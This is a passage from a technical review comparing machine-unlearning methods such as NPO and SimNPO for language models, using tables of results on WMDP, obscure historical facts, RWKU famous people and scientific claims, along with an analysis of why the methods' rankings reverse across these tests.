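| | SimNPO | 1 | 34.2 | 54.3 |
| | SimNPO | 2 | 25.5 | 28.8 |

One extra epoch takes SimNPO from mild forgetting to chance-level accuracy on biosecurity. On cybersecurity, one extra epoch wipes out nearly all the general knowledge that MMLU measures. Without retain data, SimNPO therefore works only within a narrow range of training lengths, and the right stopping point differs between fields.

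The cybersecurity rows also allow a comparison away from the floor. NPO lost 2.8 points of MMLU for 7.1 points of forgetting after three epochs, and SimNPO lost 3.9 for 9.8 after one. Both lost about 0.4 points of MMLU per point forgotten, so SimNPO forgot more in fewer epochs but was no more selective.

Their Harry Potter tests also concern pretraining knowledge, because the models weren't fine-tuned on the books first. SimNPO produced much more forgetting than NPO on Llama-3.2-3B but not on Qwen2.5-7B, where NPO lowered the score on questions about the books from 46.3 to 22.9 and SimNPO lowered it to 25.2. MMLU was practically unchanged under both methods.

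### Obscure historical facts

MMLU only checks which of the four options the model rates highest, so a model that can no longer write a sensible paragraph may still do well. This limitation affects all of these results. Singh and colleagues therefore also asked each unlearned model to follow 300 ordinary instructions and had a language model compare its responses with the original model's. The win rate counts a tie as half a win, so a perfectly preserved model should get about 0.5.

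Singh and colleagues also made the test of forgetting stricter. Three language models each wrote five rewordings of every question, 15 in all. The unlearned model answered each rewording on its own and again after three other questions with their answers. A fact counts as forgotten only if every response is wrong. On their set of 100 questions about five lesser-known historical events, the original Llama-3.2-3B model scored 31 points higher on this test than when asked each question once. After unlearning, the difference reached 43 points for one method, so a model can seem to have forgotten a fact when it has only stopped answering one phrasing of the question.

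The table gives percentages except for the win rate. "Related facts" are answers about neighboring events that the model should keep.

| Method | Forgotten facts still answered | Related facts | MMLU | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 6.0 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 32.0 | 50.4 | 57.7 | 0.10 |
| RMU | 12.0 | 59.1 | 49.6 | 0.37 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 0.48 |

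Singh and colleagues developed JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea". They had an interest in JensUn ranking first, but none in whether NPO or SimNPO ranked higher.

After unlearning with SimNPO, the model could still answer questions about roughly a third of the targeted facts, five times as many as with NPO. It also kept more of the related facts, but its responses to ordinary instructions were much worse. Its MMLU score doesn't reflect this, since it is the same as NPO's and only two points below the original model's. Fan and colleagues measured utility on WMDP only with MMLU, so either method could have done more damage there than their table shows.

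The result held on a second model, Phi-3 Mini, where SimNPO left 45% of the facts and had a win rate of 0.06, while NPO left 1% and had a win rate of 0.31. On Llama-3.1-8B, where Singh and colleagues didn't run NPO, SimNPO left 18% of the facts but cut accuracy on related facts from 80.6% to 29.0%.

The quality of NPO's responses depended more on the training setup than its forgetting did. When Singh and colleagues trained for 60 epochs on the original questions, instead of 10 epochs with added rewordings, NPO still left the model with only 3% of the facts, but accuracy on related facts fell to 14.1% and the win rate fell to 0.12, the same as SimNPO's.

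### Famous people

RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) tests how well a model can be made to forget well-known people. The forget set has several descriptive paragraphs about each person, and the test uses questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences. Singh and colleagues trained Phi-3 Mini to forget ten people at once and applied the same strict scoring.

| Method | Blanks, forgotten people | Questions, forgotten people | Blanks, related facts | Questions, related facts | Win rate |
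|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.0 | 78.6 | 59.6 | 60.8 | 0.50 |
| NPO | 55.4 | 50.4 | 38.8 | 38.0 | 0.48 |
| SimNPO | 54.2 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 45.6 | 0.47 |

SimNPO does better on every measure except the win rate, where the difference is negligible. Its lead on the questions is modest. The percentages are consistent with a test of 131 questions, so the gap between 42.7% and 50.4% is ten questions, and the difference on the blanks is about two.

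SimNPO compares somewhat better with NPO at other learning rates. At a slightly lower rate, it forgot roughly as much as NPO (59.0 and 51.9) while scoring 48.4 and 46.8 on related facts, eight to ten points above NPO. But NPO used the benchmark's retain templates and SimNPO used paragraphs about ten other people, so some of the difference may come from the retain text.

Neither method did well compared with GradDiff, which left only about 22% of the answers on both kinds of test, with a win rate of 0.42.

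### Why the order reverses

With Phi-3 Mini, SimNPO's win rate was 0.06 after forgetting the historical facts and 0.47 after forgetting the famous people, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference.

SimNPO's weighting can explain why so many historical facts survived. It gives these answers a much smaller starting weight than answers about celebrities, and the gap widens as β rises, while NPO starts both at 1. Singh and colleagues built on Dorna and colleagues' code, and others have searched β values of 3.5 and 4.5 for SimNPO. Before division by length, a β of 3.5 would give a typical historical answer a starting weight of 0.004 and a typical answer about a celebrity 0.28. At 4.5, the weights would be 0.0007 and 0.18.

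A weak push on the forget set can't explain the damage to ordinary responses, though, because it should also do little harm. The training settings are a more likely cause. On the historical facts, SimNPO used more than twice NPO's learning rate, and the training answers were too short to give the model practice in longer writing. On the famous-people test, which used paragraphs instead, NPO, SimNPO and GradDiff all kept win rates above 0.4.

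JensUn used the same short answers without harm, but its retain loss only trains the model to reproduce the original model's predictions. GradDiff fits this explanation less well, since its win rate rose from 0.21 to 0.31 as Singh and colleagues raised its retain weight from 0.5 to 0.8, then fell to 0.18 at 0.98.

Tuning the retain weight and learning rate within the tested ranges didn't fix SimNPO's poor performance. Varying the retain weight between 0.5 and 1.1 left 25% to 33% of the facts in place, with win rates of 0.06 to 0.12. Raising the learning rate cut the surviving facts to 8%, but MMLU fell to 46.4 and the win rate to 0.01. The forget weight stayed at 0.125 throughout, so these runs don't cover the settings under which SimNPO did well on famous people.

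Singh and colleagues' explanation is that nothing keeps SimNPO close to the original model. The data are consistent with this explanation but also with others. Nothing keeps SimNPO close to the original on the famous-people test either, yet its responses there were nearly as good as the original's. NPO, which keeps a frozen copy of the original model, had the same win rate as SimNPO after the longer training.

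### Scientific claims

Paul and colleagues tested whether a model can forget a claim, not just a set of questions about it. They extracted 170 claims from computer science papers in the corpus used to train OLMo, an open language model, and wrote two sets of 536 questions about them, worded differently. They unlearned one set and tested on both. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers. Both methods used a retain loss. In the rows marked LoRA, they trained only adapters.

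| Model and training | Set unlearned | Before | NPO | SimNPO | Other set, before | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, all weights | 1 | 94.2 | 74.8 | 64.7 | 89.2 | 90.1 | 89.2 |
| OLMo, all weights | 2 | 89.2 | 77.8 | 46.1 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 92.4 |
| OLMo, LoRA | 1 | 94.2 | 81.5 | 70.0 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| OLMo, LoRA | 2 | 89.2 | 82.3 | 86.8 | 94.2 | 89.9 | 89.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 1 | 93.7 | 70.3 | 81.5 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 80.4 |
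| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 2 | 77.6 | 66.2 | 60.6 | 93.7 | 93.1 | 92.7 |

SimNPO made models forget more of the questions used in unlearning than NPO did in four of the six comparisons, by a wide margin when all of OLMo's weights could change. Some of that lead may come from the settings, since Paul and colleagues trained SimNPO at twice NPO's learning rate. They also set β to 0.3 for both methods. At that value, SimNPO's weight doesn't fall to one half until the average log-probability has dropped by about 3.7, so their version is close to length-divided GradDiff.

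On the other set, the scores hardly changed under either method, and on Llama they sometimes rose. The models could evidently still produce the claims when asked in different words.

The kinds of error also support this. In the LoRA run on OLMo's first set, SimNPO made 62 more errors than NPO, and 45 of these came from one question format. In this format, the model reads two statements and decides whether each is true and whether the second explains the first. On 342 questions of this format about other papers, SimNPO's model made 84 errors and NPO's made 48. Paul and colleagues observed that unlearned models often judged both statements correctly and then denied that one explained the other.

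The problem is clearest on true/false questions. After unlearning the first set, the SimNPO model got 38 of that set's 101 true/false questions wrong but answered all 101 in the reworded set correctly.
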